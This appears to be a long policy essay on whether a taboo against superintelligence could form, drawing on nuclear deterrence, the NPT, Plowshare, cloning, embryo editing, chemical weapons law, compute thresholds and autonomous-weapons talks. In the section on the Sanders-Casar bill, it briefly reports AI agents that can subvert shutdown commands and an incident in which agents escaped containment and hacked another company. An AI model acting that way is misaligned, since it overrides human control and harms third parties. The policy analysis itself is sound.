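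That balance could easily break down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Leaving the projects exposed to sabotage would avoid this, but that is itself a kind of restraint, which someone would have to enforce.

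Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact limits, since US generals have been vague about which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a laboratory could hand over its research to AI gradually and in private, which would be much harder to notice than a national blackout.

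The political scientist James Fearon questions the premise, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country could survive its rival's success, and its threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed state would be less credible. But governments may not share his confidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

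### What made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible

MAIM is based on the assumption that rivals who can hurt each other will eventually find it worthwhile to cooperate. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND find support for this in nuclear history, in a 2025 report that Hatz summarizes. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded, they argue, because by then both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would look like and what they would gain from mutual restraint.

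Vulnerability was probably not enough by itself. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between the superpowers, who saw that many more countries might soon build the bomb. The superpowers gave up very little under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while those that had tested them promised only not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

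The treaty is therefore a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from others than for giving up superintelligence. The United States and China could both want to stop terrorists from obtaining AI that helps design viruses, and cooperate on that while still racing each other.

### The United States and China in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. In May they agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI at that meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

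In September, the United States and China established a dialogue in Washington on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", so the dialogue is about AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

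Trump and Xi agreed on joint "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19 (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But on the day of the meeting, Trump also rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before they met.

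So far this is crisis management, and neither country has promised not to build a particular system. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later, which is mildly encouraging. But the hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and China have had no comparable scare over AI.

The two countries are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. Their vulnerability in AI is harder to compare, because nobody can count AI power the way inspectors count missiles. Rendall and colleagues expect the two sides to disagree about who is ahead, and a secret cyberattack could leave one of them weaker than it realizes. Both might then feel confident of winning, but mutual deterrence requires both to know they could lose.

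The column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that some US policymakers want to extend the country's AI lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China will settle for a poor deal to avoid a worse one. Mahmood puts the current lead at six to twelve months but gives no source. He says that every past strategic arms agreement between two countries was either between rough equals or came after one side concluded that it could not win.

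The policymakers' plan relies on China reaching that conclusion. It might work, but China would have good reason to see the result as another Baruch Plan and to abandon it once it caught up. Distrust adds to the problem. A paper from NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, maintains that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States complies. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, but fear that American policy could provoke it to start.

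### How long enforcement would have to last

Restraint based on force lasts only while the force works. Barnett and Scher think researchers might need decades to learn how to resume AI development safely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not intend the standoff they describe to last that long. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until governments can build a system that is easier to verify.

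Even small risks add up over such periods. If enforcement had a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty. A 90 percent chance of lasting fifty years would require an annual risk of no more than about 0.2 percent. The actual risk would change over time as inspectors gained experience and cheaper computing made cheating easier. A single failure might be irreversible, because a superintelligent system could be impossible to recall.

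An internalized norm would reduce this burden, so supporters of deterrence have reason to want one to develop, even if they don't count on it.

### From enforcement to obligation

Nuclear non-use began for mixed reasons and later became something closer to a duty. Enforced restraint in AI could conceivably develop the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt as security officials grasp the danger.

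The threats might hasten this change. A government that proposed to sabotage a foreign laboratory would have to explain why the project was intolerable, and some people would come to believe the explanation whatever the government's motives. Soviet propaganda against the bomb worked partly in this way. Inspections could also help by creating a profession whose members took the rule for granted. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, connects the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the stigma on nuclear weapons, although the superpowers negotiated the treaty largely out of self-interest.

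But several features of MAIM would make restraint harder to internalize. The nuclear taboo drew much of its strength from restraint toward enemies without nuclear weapons, as in Korea and Vietnam. Abandoning an AI project that rivals would have destroyed anyway would not set that example. Secrecy would also leave later leaders with few known examples of restraint to follow, because when a training run fails, the public may never learn whether the cause was a government's decision, a software fault or a foreign attack.

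The objection behind MAIM is also the wrong one for a taboo. Hendrycks and Khoja condemn a unilateral bid for superintelligence mainly because it would let one state dominate the rest. A government could fully agree and still want the system for itself. It would then wait out the standoff, keeping its researchers and chips ready for when sabotage no longer worked.

Attacks could harden this attitude. Citizens of a country whose data centers had been bombed would probably resent the attack, and their leaders would find it difficult to defend the rule behind it. A negotiated agreement would be more likely to gain legitimacy. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises of non-aggression, or a share in AI's benefits, might help states move from threats to such an agreement. If a government refused to build superintelligence, or condemned an ally's attempt, when no rival could stop it, that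 would be evidence that a norm was taking hold.

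## Whether civilian benefits prevent stigma

Since 1945, governments or professions have held back from some technologies even though their backers promised large civilian benefits. Skeptics expect that a government would find it hard to turn down superintelligence because it would give up enormous benefits. They also doubt that people will come to abhor a technology that helps them at work or might cure their children.

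### Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes

In June 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission announced Plowshare, a program to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) points out that people had not yet decided nuclear explosions were something to avoid. The US Department of Energy's official history, *Plowshare Program*, describes plans to use some explosions to dig canals, harbors and road cuts, and others, deep underground, to crack rock and release natural gas or oil. Between 1961 and 1973 the United States set off 35 nuclear explosives in 27 Plowshare tests.

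Project Plowshare, the US program to develop civilian uses for nuclear explosions, never dug a harbor or a canal. In 1959, the physicist Edward Teller promoted a plan to blast a harbor in Alaska. The Inupiat residents of Point Hope, about 48 kilometers from the site, organized against it, and ecologists found that radioactivity passed from lichen to caribou to the people who ate them. Planners also wanted to cut a new canal across Central America. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) reports that up to 30,000 people might have had to leave their homes for it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was another obstacle, because it prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders.

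Releasing natural gas looked more promising, and energy companies helped pay for three tests in New Mexico and Colorado. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the companies never sold any of the gas. By 1974 the gas tests had cost about $82 million, and officials estimated that 25 years of production would recover at most 40 percent of that. Meanwhile, engineers were developing hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock without a nuclear explosion. The Department of Energy dates the end of Plowshare to 1975, and other histories to 1977.

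Cost would have been reason enough to stop, but revulsion seems to have contributed. According to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998), engineers had reduced the expected radiation dose from the gas to less than 1 percent of what people receive from natural sources. But by the early 1970s, it was nearly impossible to get Americans to accept any product that contained even a little radioactivity. They treated the gas as tainted, much as people had earlier treated chemical weapons as a kind of poison.

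The Soviet program is a better test of whether benefits protect a technology, because Soviet industry used the explosions. Nordyke counts 122 of them between 1965 and 1988. More than half either made caverns in salt to store a liquid by-product of natural gas or sent shock waves through the Earth to map deep rock. Others sealed gas wells that had blown out of control. The program ended in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev suspended nuclear weapons tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, though the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the treaty has not yet entered into force.

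A ban on weapons tests could hardly have exempted peaceful explosions, because the devices were so similar that nobody could separate the two uses. The Atomic Energy Commission had classified Plowshare as secret because of this similarity. In 1958 a Soviet delegate accused the Americans of using Plowshare as a cover for weapons tests, and India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. Peaceful explosions therefore had to end along with weapons tests, which the Soviet Union could accept because it had other ways to store fuel and survey rock.

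### Nuclear power

Nuclear power remained legitimate while the taboo on the bomb formed. Two Plowshare physicists, Harold Brown and Gerald Johnson, wrote in 1958 that the reactor had become a symbol of the constructive uses of atomic energy and the bomb a symbol of destruction. They hoped to show that explosions could be constructive too, but failed. The United States went on to build nearly 100 reactors.

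A reactor releases its energy slowly and can't explode like a bomb, so people could approve of reactors and condemn bombs. But a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert their fuel to weapons. Keeping a useful technology separate from a forbidden one can therefore take continual work, even when the two look different.

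Nuclear power also acquired a stigma in some places. Pell writes that popular enthusiasm in the United States faded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, although high costs also held the industry back. Germany once got more than a quarter of its electricity from reactors and closed the last of them in 2023, while neighboring France still gets most of its electricity that way. Nuclear power's usefulness evidently did not protect it in Germany. But Germany had other ways to generate electricity, and it might have decided differently if closing the reactors had meant living without power.

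### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Governments moved quickly against human reproductive cloning after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Members of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, declared the practice contrary to human dignity that year, and many countries outlawed it. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since, although laboratories have cloned monkeys and companies sell cloned pets.

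Countries lost very little by forgoing reproductive cloning. It might have given a few infertile people a genetically related child, and most of them had other ways to become parents. Agreement broke down when the proposed ban began to affect a more useful practice, the cloning of embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted on a declaration that its critics read as condemning all human cloning, including this research. It passed by only 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, although hardly any of the opposing governments wanted to allow cloned babies.

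Heritable genome editing has a stronger medical case. It means starting a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm whose DNA has been changed, so that the child can pass on the change. The rules generally distinguish this from editing embryos for laboratory research. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which none allowed heritable editing and 70 had clear policies against it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that 11 countries explicitly permitted laboratory editing and 56 had no policy on it.

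Germany, Canada and Australia prohibit the practice by statute, and most European Union members have ratified the Oviedo Convention, which bans it, as The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) explains. In the United States, a provision of roughly 100 words stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos. Congress has to renew the provision every year, and has done so in its spending bills for about a decade.

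In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics already had reliable ways to keep a father from passing it on. Greely (2019), a law professor who specializes in bioethics, wrote that the scientist had expected to be seen as a hero or a pioneer. Instead he met almost universal condemnation. Greely urged scientists to ostracize him whatever the Chinese courts decided, so that nobody ambitious would see the experiment as a route to fame.

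A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practicing medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law to ban the implantation of edited embryos. The norm against implanting them survived his violation, as the norm against chemical weapons has survived several, because nearly everyone condemned what he did and hardly anyone treated it as a precedent. Some of the condemnation was about his methods, which even people who favored embryo editing considered secretive and premature.

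The benefits people were giving up were also small. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Other countries have more of them. In sub-Saharan Africa, there may be thousands of couples whose children would all inherit the mutations that cause sickle cell disease.

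Doctors are also allowed to edit the cells of patients who have already been born, since those changes do not normally pass to their children. In 2023, the FDA approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, for sickle cell disease. Restraint on heritable editing therefore left most of the medical value of gene editing available.

### Companies return to embryo editing

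Since 2025, several startups have tried to turn embryo editing into a business. In August of that year, NPR (2025) interviewed Cathy Tie about her company, the first to announce that it wanted to make gene-edited babies. She named it Manhattan Project, after the program that built the atomic bomb, and hoped to create a trillion-dollar business, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A*. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

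Some of these companies have looked for ways around the prohibition. *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026) reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. A rival startup, Preventive, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. The technology is also improving. In June 2026, Columbia University researchers described a more precise way to edit human embryos, though they did not intend the embryos for pregnancies (Dattaro, 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*).

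Many scientists still defend the norm. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, arguing that the medical need was questionable because safer alternatives existed (ISCT, 2025). Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, adding that the safety and ethical problems remained unsolved. After the Columbia result, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler also asked for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026).

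But other evidence suggests that the norm is not deeply internalized. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". A 2026 column excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists who privately want a more liberal approach but are too timid to say so. In Hurd's terms, these scientists comply out of self-interest, to protect their reputations. Their silence makes the norm look stronger than it is, and the norm could weaken quickly if a few respected researchers spoke up.

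The legal scholar Kerry Lynn Macintosh worries that a moratorium would instead reinforce people's existing bias toward the status quo and make it hard ever to agree on allowing even valuable uses, according to a summary in BioEdge (2025). If she is right, a temporary ban on superintelligence could become a taboo. The stem cell society's change of wording suggests that professional rules, at least, can loosen.

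The proposed ban on superintelligence would last until scientists agreed that the technology was safe, and embryo editing also shows how hard such a condition can be to meet. A clinic can test only a few cells from an embryo without destroying it, and editing often changes some cells and not others. A 2020 report by American and British academies found it "difficult to envision" how anyone could check every cell before starting a pregnancy. Critics of the superintelligence ban similarly ask how anyone could prove such a system safe without building it. If nobody knows how to meet the condition for lifting a ban, the ban is in effect permanent for as long as people take the condition seriously.

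The temptation would be much greater if editing could improve healthy children. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that using editing to prevent disease had little benefit, because embryo screening already does so, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Many experts doubt that editing could make children smarter, since so many genes affect intelligence. If it could, embryo screening would no longer be an adequate substitute. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that even reluctant parents would feel pressure to follow those who used it. The conference's organizer, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, sees smarter children as one of humanity's best hopes of surviving AI, so fear of AI can become a reason to break the norm against editing.

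No company has yet announced a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so the norm has held for the eight years since the twins were born. But the benefits of breaking it have been small or uncertain throughout that time.

### What the cases have in common

| Technology | Benefits of using it | Substitutes | Could the useful part continue? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Modest | Ordinary explosives, hydraulic fracturing | No, because the devices were so close to weapons | Stopped after 1988 |
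| Nuclear power | Large | Coal, gas, wind and others | Yes, with inspections | Legitimate in most countries, stigmatized in some |
| Reproductive cloning | Very small | Other ways to become a parent | Yes, in animals and research | No credible births |
| Heritable genome editing | Small for disease, perhaps large for enhancement | Embryo screening, treating patients | Yes, in patients and laboratories | Condemned violation, renewed commercial interest |

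A useful technology can become stigmatized, so the skeptics' claim is too strong as a general rule. But a weaker version fits every case in the table. People gave up benefits that were small, that they could get in a similar form another way, or that they expected only in the distant future. In none of these cases did a society give up something it depended on heavily and had no substitute for.

Peaceful nuclear explosions also show that people can ban a technology even when they can't separate its useful and dangerous parts. The outcome depends on whether they care more about keeping the benefits or preventing the dangers. People valued peaceful explosions less than a test ban, so the explosions ended along with the weapons tests. AI as a whole is worth far more to people than those explosions were, so if they couldn't separate superintelligence from ordinary AI, they would probably keep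 both.

### How useful AI has become

More than a billion people now use AI, and in 2026 it also contributed to new results in mathematics and science.

Chatbots are in heavy use, but most people who use one could still do their jobs without it. Dependence may grow as companies reorganize their work around AI and new employees never learn to work without it.

Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist interviewed by Undark, describes what philosophers call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can still shape it but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, people may rely on it too much to change course. A taboo on AI as a whole would already be late by this reasoning. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, so a taboo on it would still be early, if people could refuse it and keep the AI they have.

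### Can superintelligence be separated from useful AI?

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence say people could still have the civilian benefits of AI, because today's tools are not superintelligent and would stay in use. Specialized systems could also keep improving. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, doesn't need to write software or make business plans.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not support a ban, but their work offers another argument for separability. If people take decades to absorb a new technology, as they believe, then hospitals, schools and businesses have gained only a small part of the benefit of existing models. They would lose little for years if development of more capable AI halted, because they would still be learning to use the models they had.

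The main argument against separability is that many of the most useful models are general-purpose. The same model can write software, summarize medical research and work on a mathematical problem, so a developer who improves it for one task often improves it for others. The abilities are also hard to divide, since careful reasoning about numbers can help prove a theorem or break a code.

Each improvement in AI is also valuable in itself. A hospital would want a model that missed fewer tumors, and a software company would want one that made fewer mistakes. They would have reason to pay for the next step toward superintelligence even if they didn't want superintelligence itself. A developer who stops therefore gives up a better product, whereas embryo-editing researchers can stop before the forbidden step, starting a pregnancy, without losing anything from their laboratory research.

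Disagreement about the size of the danger matters less if the danger grows quickly. Suppose each new generation of models brings benefits worth 10 units, while its expected harm (the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do) starts at 1 unit and doubles each generation. The expected harm is 8 in the fourth generation and 16 in the fifth, so people should stop after the fourth. Someone who thinks the danger is ten times smaller would stop after the seventh. The two positions are only three generations apart, so people might agree to stop somewhere in between.

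If the danger instead rises by 10 percent with each generation, the first person would stop after generation 25 and the second after generation 49, so they would disagree for 24 generations while new benefits kept arriving. A taboo is therefore much more plausible if the danger increases sharply at some point. Recursive self-improvement might be such a point, if handing research over to AI suddenly made progress much faster. But laboratories already benefit from AI that helps with research, so even stopping there would mean giving up something useful.

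Other kinds of AI restraint would interfere less with civilian benefits. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would not affect hospitals or programmers. A ban on machines that choose human targets would limit armies but have almost no effect on civilian uses of AI. Under either ban, the useful technology could continue, as animal cloning did.

For superintelligence, people might have to draw the line well before the danger and knowingly give up some harmless benefits. In *A case for AI taboos*, Schneider argues for going this far. He proposes taboos on everyday uses of AI, such as giving chatbots humanlike names, and says taboos usually forbid more than the wrong they guard against because people misjudge how close to it they can safely go. Some religions, for example, forbid all statues to prevent the worship of a few. The 2005 cloning vote suggests this approach is risky, because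 governments that agreed on the central prohibition split when the wording also covered research that some of them wanted to keep.

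## What would be forbidden, and whether anyone could see it

No government could explode a nuclear bomb over a city and claim it had done something else. Instruments around the world would detect the blast within minutes, and everyone would agree on what had happened. A taboo on some kind of AI would also need an act to forbid, but most of the acts people have proposed are hard to define, and some would leave nothing for an outsider to see.

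### Weapons made from ordinary chemicals

Diplomats met a similar problem with poison gas. At a Geneva conference on regulating the arms trade in May 1925, the American senator Theodore Burton proposed also banning exports of gases intended for war. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes how the proposal failed. A military committee asked scientists which chemicals the ban should cover, and learned that industry used all of them every day. A French professor said that making medicines differed very little from making the substances used in war, and an American professor said that factories could switch to weapons almost overnight.

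An export ban would also have favored countries with chemical industries, which could go on making gas for themselves. Several delegates objected to this, and a British colonel pointed out that stopping the export of gas would not stop anyone from using it. The committee unanimously rejected the trade ban and recommended that all nations outlaw chemical warfare itself. The Geneva Protocol, which followed in June, forbade the use of gas in war and left the chemical industry alone. It had no inspectors, but a gas attack is hard to hide completely because it leaves victims and chemical traces.

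The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 was harder to design because it bans possession as well as use. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against gas. Chlorine is therefore legal for purifying drinking water but counts as a chemical weapon in a bomb. The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was illegal even though it was not then on any of the Convention's lists.

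Inspectors can't see what a country intends to do with a chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on things they can measure. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many people in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies must report production above certain amounts, and inspectors check that their records and equipment match.

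The amount of a chemical is good evidence of what it is for. A laboratory with a few grams of sarin may be testing gas masks, but a warehouse full of it has no peaceful use. The Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member did so in the Convention's first 25 years, and Syria hid part of its stockpile, so the system works best where governments cooperate.

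A ban based on purpose could work for some uses of AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids anyone to develop a nerve agent for war, whether or not they use AI to design it. A rule against letting machines launch nuclear weapons would likewise forbid that use and leave the software legal for everything else.

But a ban by purpose would work badly for superintelligence. The people trying to build it mostly say they want to cure diseases or make money. If Miotti is right that nobody could control the result, their good intentions would make no difference, and the ban would permit the projects he fears. The number of chips a company has would not reveal much about its purpose either, because it could use the same chips to run a chatbot or to train a far more capable system. A user can also change a finished model's purpose in seconds by typing new instructions. People who draft bans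 on superintelligence have therefore tried to define it by the computing that goes into a system or by what the system can do.

### A limit on computing

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An inspector could not test for that before the system existed, so the draft limits the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

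| Total computing used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft would bar anyone from keeping advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. So a small company could cross the lower threshold unnoticed with chips it legally owned, but it couldn't easily cross the upper one. A group that hid 1,000 chips, worth about $30 million, could reach the upper threshold in a little over three weeks.

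Companies passed the upper threshold some time ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the draft, people could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because no one knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high could be disastrous. They expect better algorithms to get more capability out of the same computing every year, so the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

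The limit is precise, but a training run just above it, at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is hardly morally worse than one just below it, at 0.9 × 10²⁴. European Union law already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and developers who cross that threshold take on extra duties without disgrace.

Nuclear testing is a discouraging precedent for numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons underground. They then argued for years about whether some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because seismologists could only estimate the size of an explosion. Campaigners kept demanding an end to all tests. Schelling observed of nuclear use that zero is much easier to agree on than any other number. Banning all AI training would mean giving up nearly all modern AI, so the draft treaty has to set a limit above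 zero.

Still, a number could support a norm that people already believed in. People think drunk driving is wrong because it endangers others. A legal limit such as 0.05 percent blood alcohol sets the point where the law steps in, even if nobody attaches moral weight to the exact figure. A limit on computing could serve the same purpose if people first came to see racing toward superintelligence as reckless.

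### A limit on what a system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, defines superintelligence by capability. According to the sponsors' summary, a system counts as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they did. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

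The first part sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Existing models already match most people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of writing. A prosecutor could argue that this is a broad range of tasks and that the bill outlaws products already on sale. The sponsors could reply that "broad" means more than that, but courts would have to decide where the line fell, and a norm with such an uncertain line would be hard to internalize.

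The clause about easy modification creates another difficulty. Users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so a developer can't be sure in advance what others will manage to do with it.

The ban would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits, which are supposed to give warning before a system becomes superintelligent. Common Dreams reports that these include programs that can subvert a shutdown command. This ability is a better subject for a taboo than an amount of computation, because anyone can understand the objection to a machine that its owners can't switch off. The sponsors' announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

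Dangerous abilities in AI come in degrees. An AI agent that can write software and operate a computer probably has some ability to interfere with a shutdown, even if it never does so. Precursors under the Chemical Weapons Convention are substances with known formulas, which a laboratory can identify in a sample. AI developers have to test for dangerous abilities, and their tests can miss some.

Developers also don't fully know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. An AI company could therefore build a forbidden system by accident and find out afterward, whereas a chemist who makes sarin knows what he is making. To avoid this, developers would have to stop well short of the forbidden capabilities. They would also need to report their own accidents routinely, and a strong stigma could discourage them from doing so.

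According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also direct the US government to seek international agreements. Other countries would have to accept a definition too, and the talks on autonomous weapons show how long that can take.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

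Campaigners have long wanted a rule that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". The phrase is hard to oppose, so it attracts wide support, but governments disagree about what a person would have to do. An officer might approve every strike, or might choose the area, the hour and the kind of target and let the weapon search for targets on its own. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that some governments think the law requires a person to keep making decisions throughout, while others say it depends on the situation. For example, a ship shooting down missiles in empty ocean may need less human involvement than a drone over a town.

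By 2025 most governments had accepted a compromise proposed by the chair of the talks, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They could agree on this wording partly because it left their disagreements unresolved. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross maintained that existing law already requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance but not a legal requirement. India and Israel asked whether it would apply to the design of a weapon as well as its use.

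Governments also argued about which weapons to cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft the expert group was negotiating, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three abilities, since a looser one might include ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand and others thought mentioning identification would leave too many weapons out. Bruun and colleagues see these disputes as a sign of what each government hoped to exempt.

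The definitions are even harder to apply to real weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes drones that can switch between a mode in which a person authorizes the attack and one in which software does. Other programs only advise commanders but still influence whom they kill. Critics also say that the American definition could include naval mines, a much older automatic weapon. The paper instead proposes special oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and has some autonomy in targeting or in advising on the use of force, even if a person supervises it. This test would cover more of the weapons that now worry people, but it would make a poor taboo because armies already use such systems widely and the proposal calls for scrutinizing them more closely, not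 giving them up.

In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair recorded that the group had settled on a definition based on what a weapon "is capable of" doing and had declined to adopt proposals based on its purpose or primary function. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach. The group's definition stops a manufacturer from excusing an autonomous drone by saying that it was designed for a human pilot. But a software update could give an ordinary drone the forbidden ability, and someone inspecting the aircraft would see no difference.

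The group's final text was weaker than many governments had wanted. Human Rights Watch had complained in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), that an earlier requirement for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable had disappeared. On the last day of talks in September, American and Russian diplomats pushed through further deletions, Tan Jingjing (2026) of Xinhua reported, citing an investigation by The Washington Post. They removed language on predictable and reliable operation, and on ethics. They also removed a requirement that people review AI-selected targets before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The group adopted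 its report by consensus on September 4.

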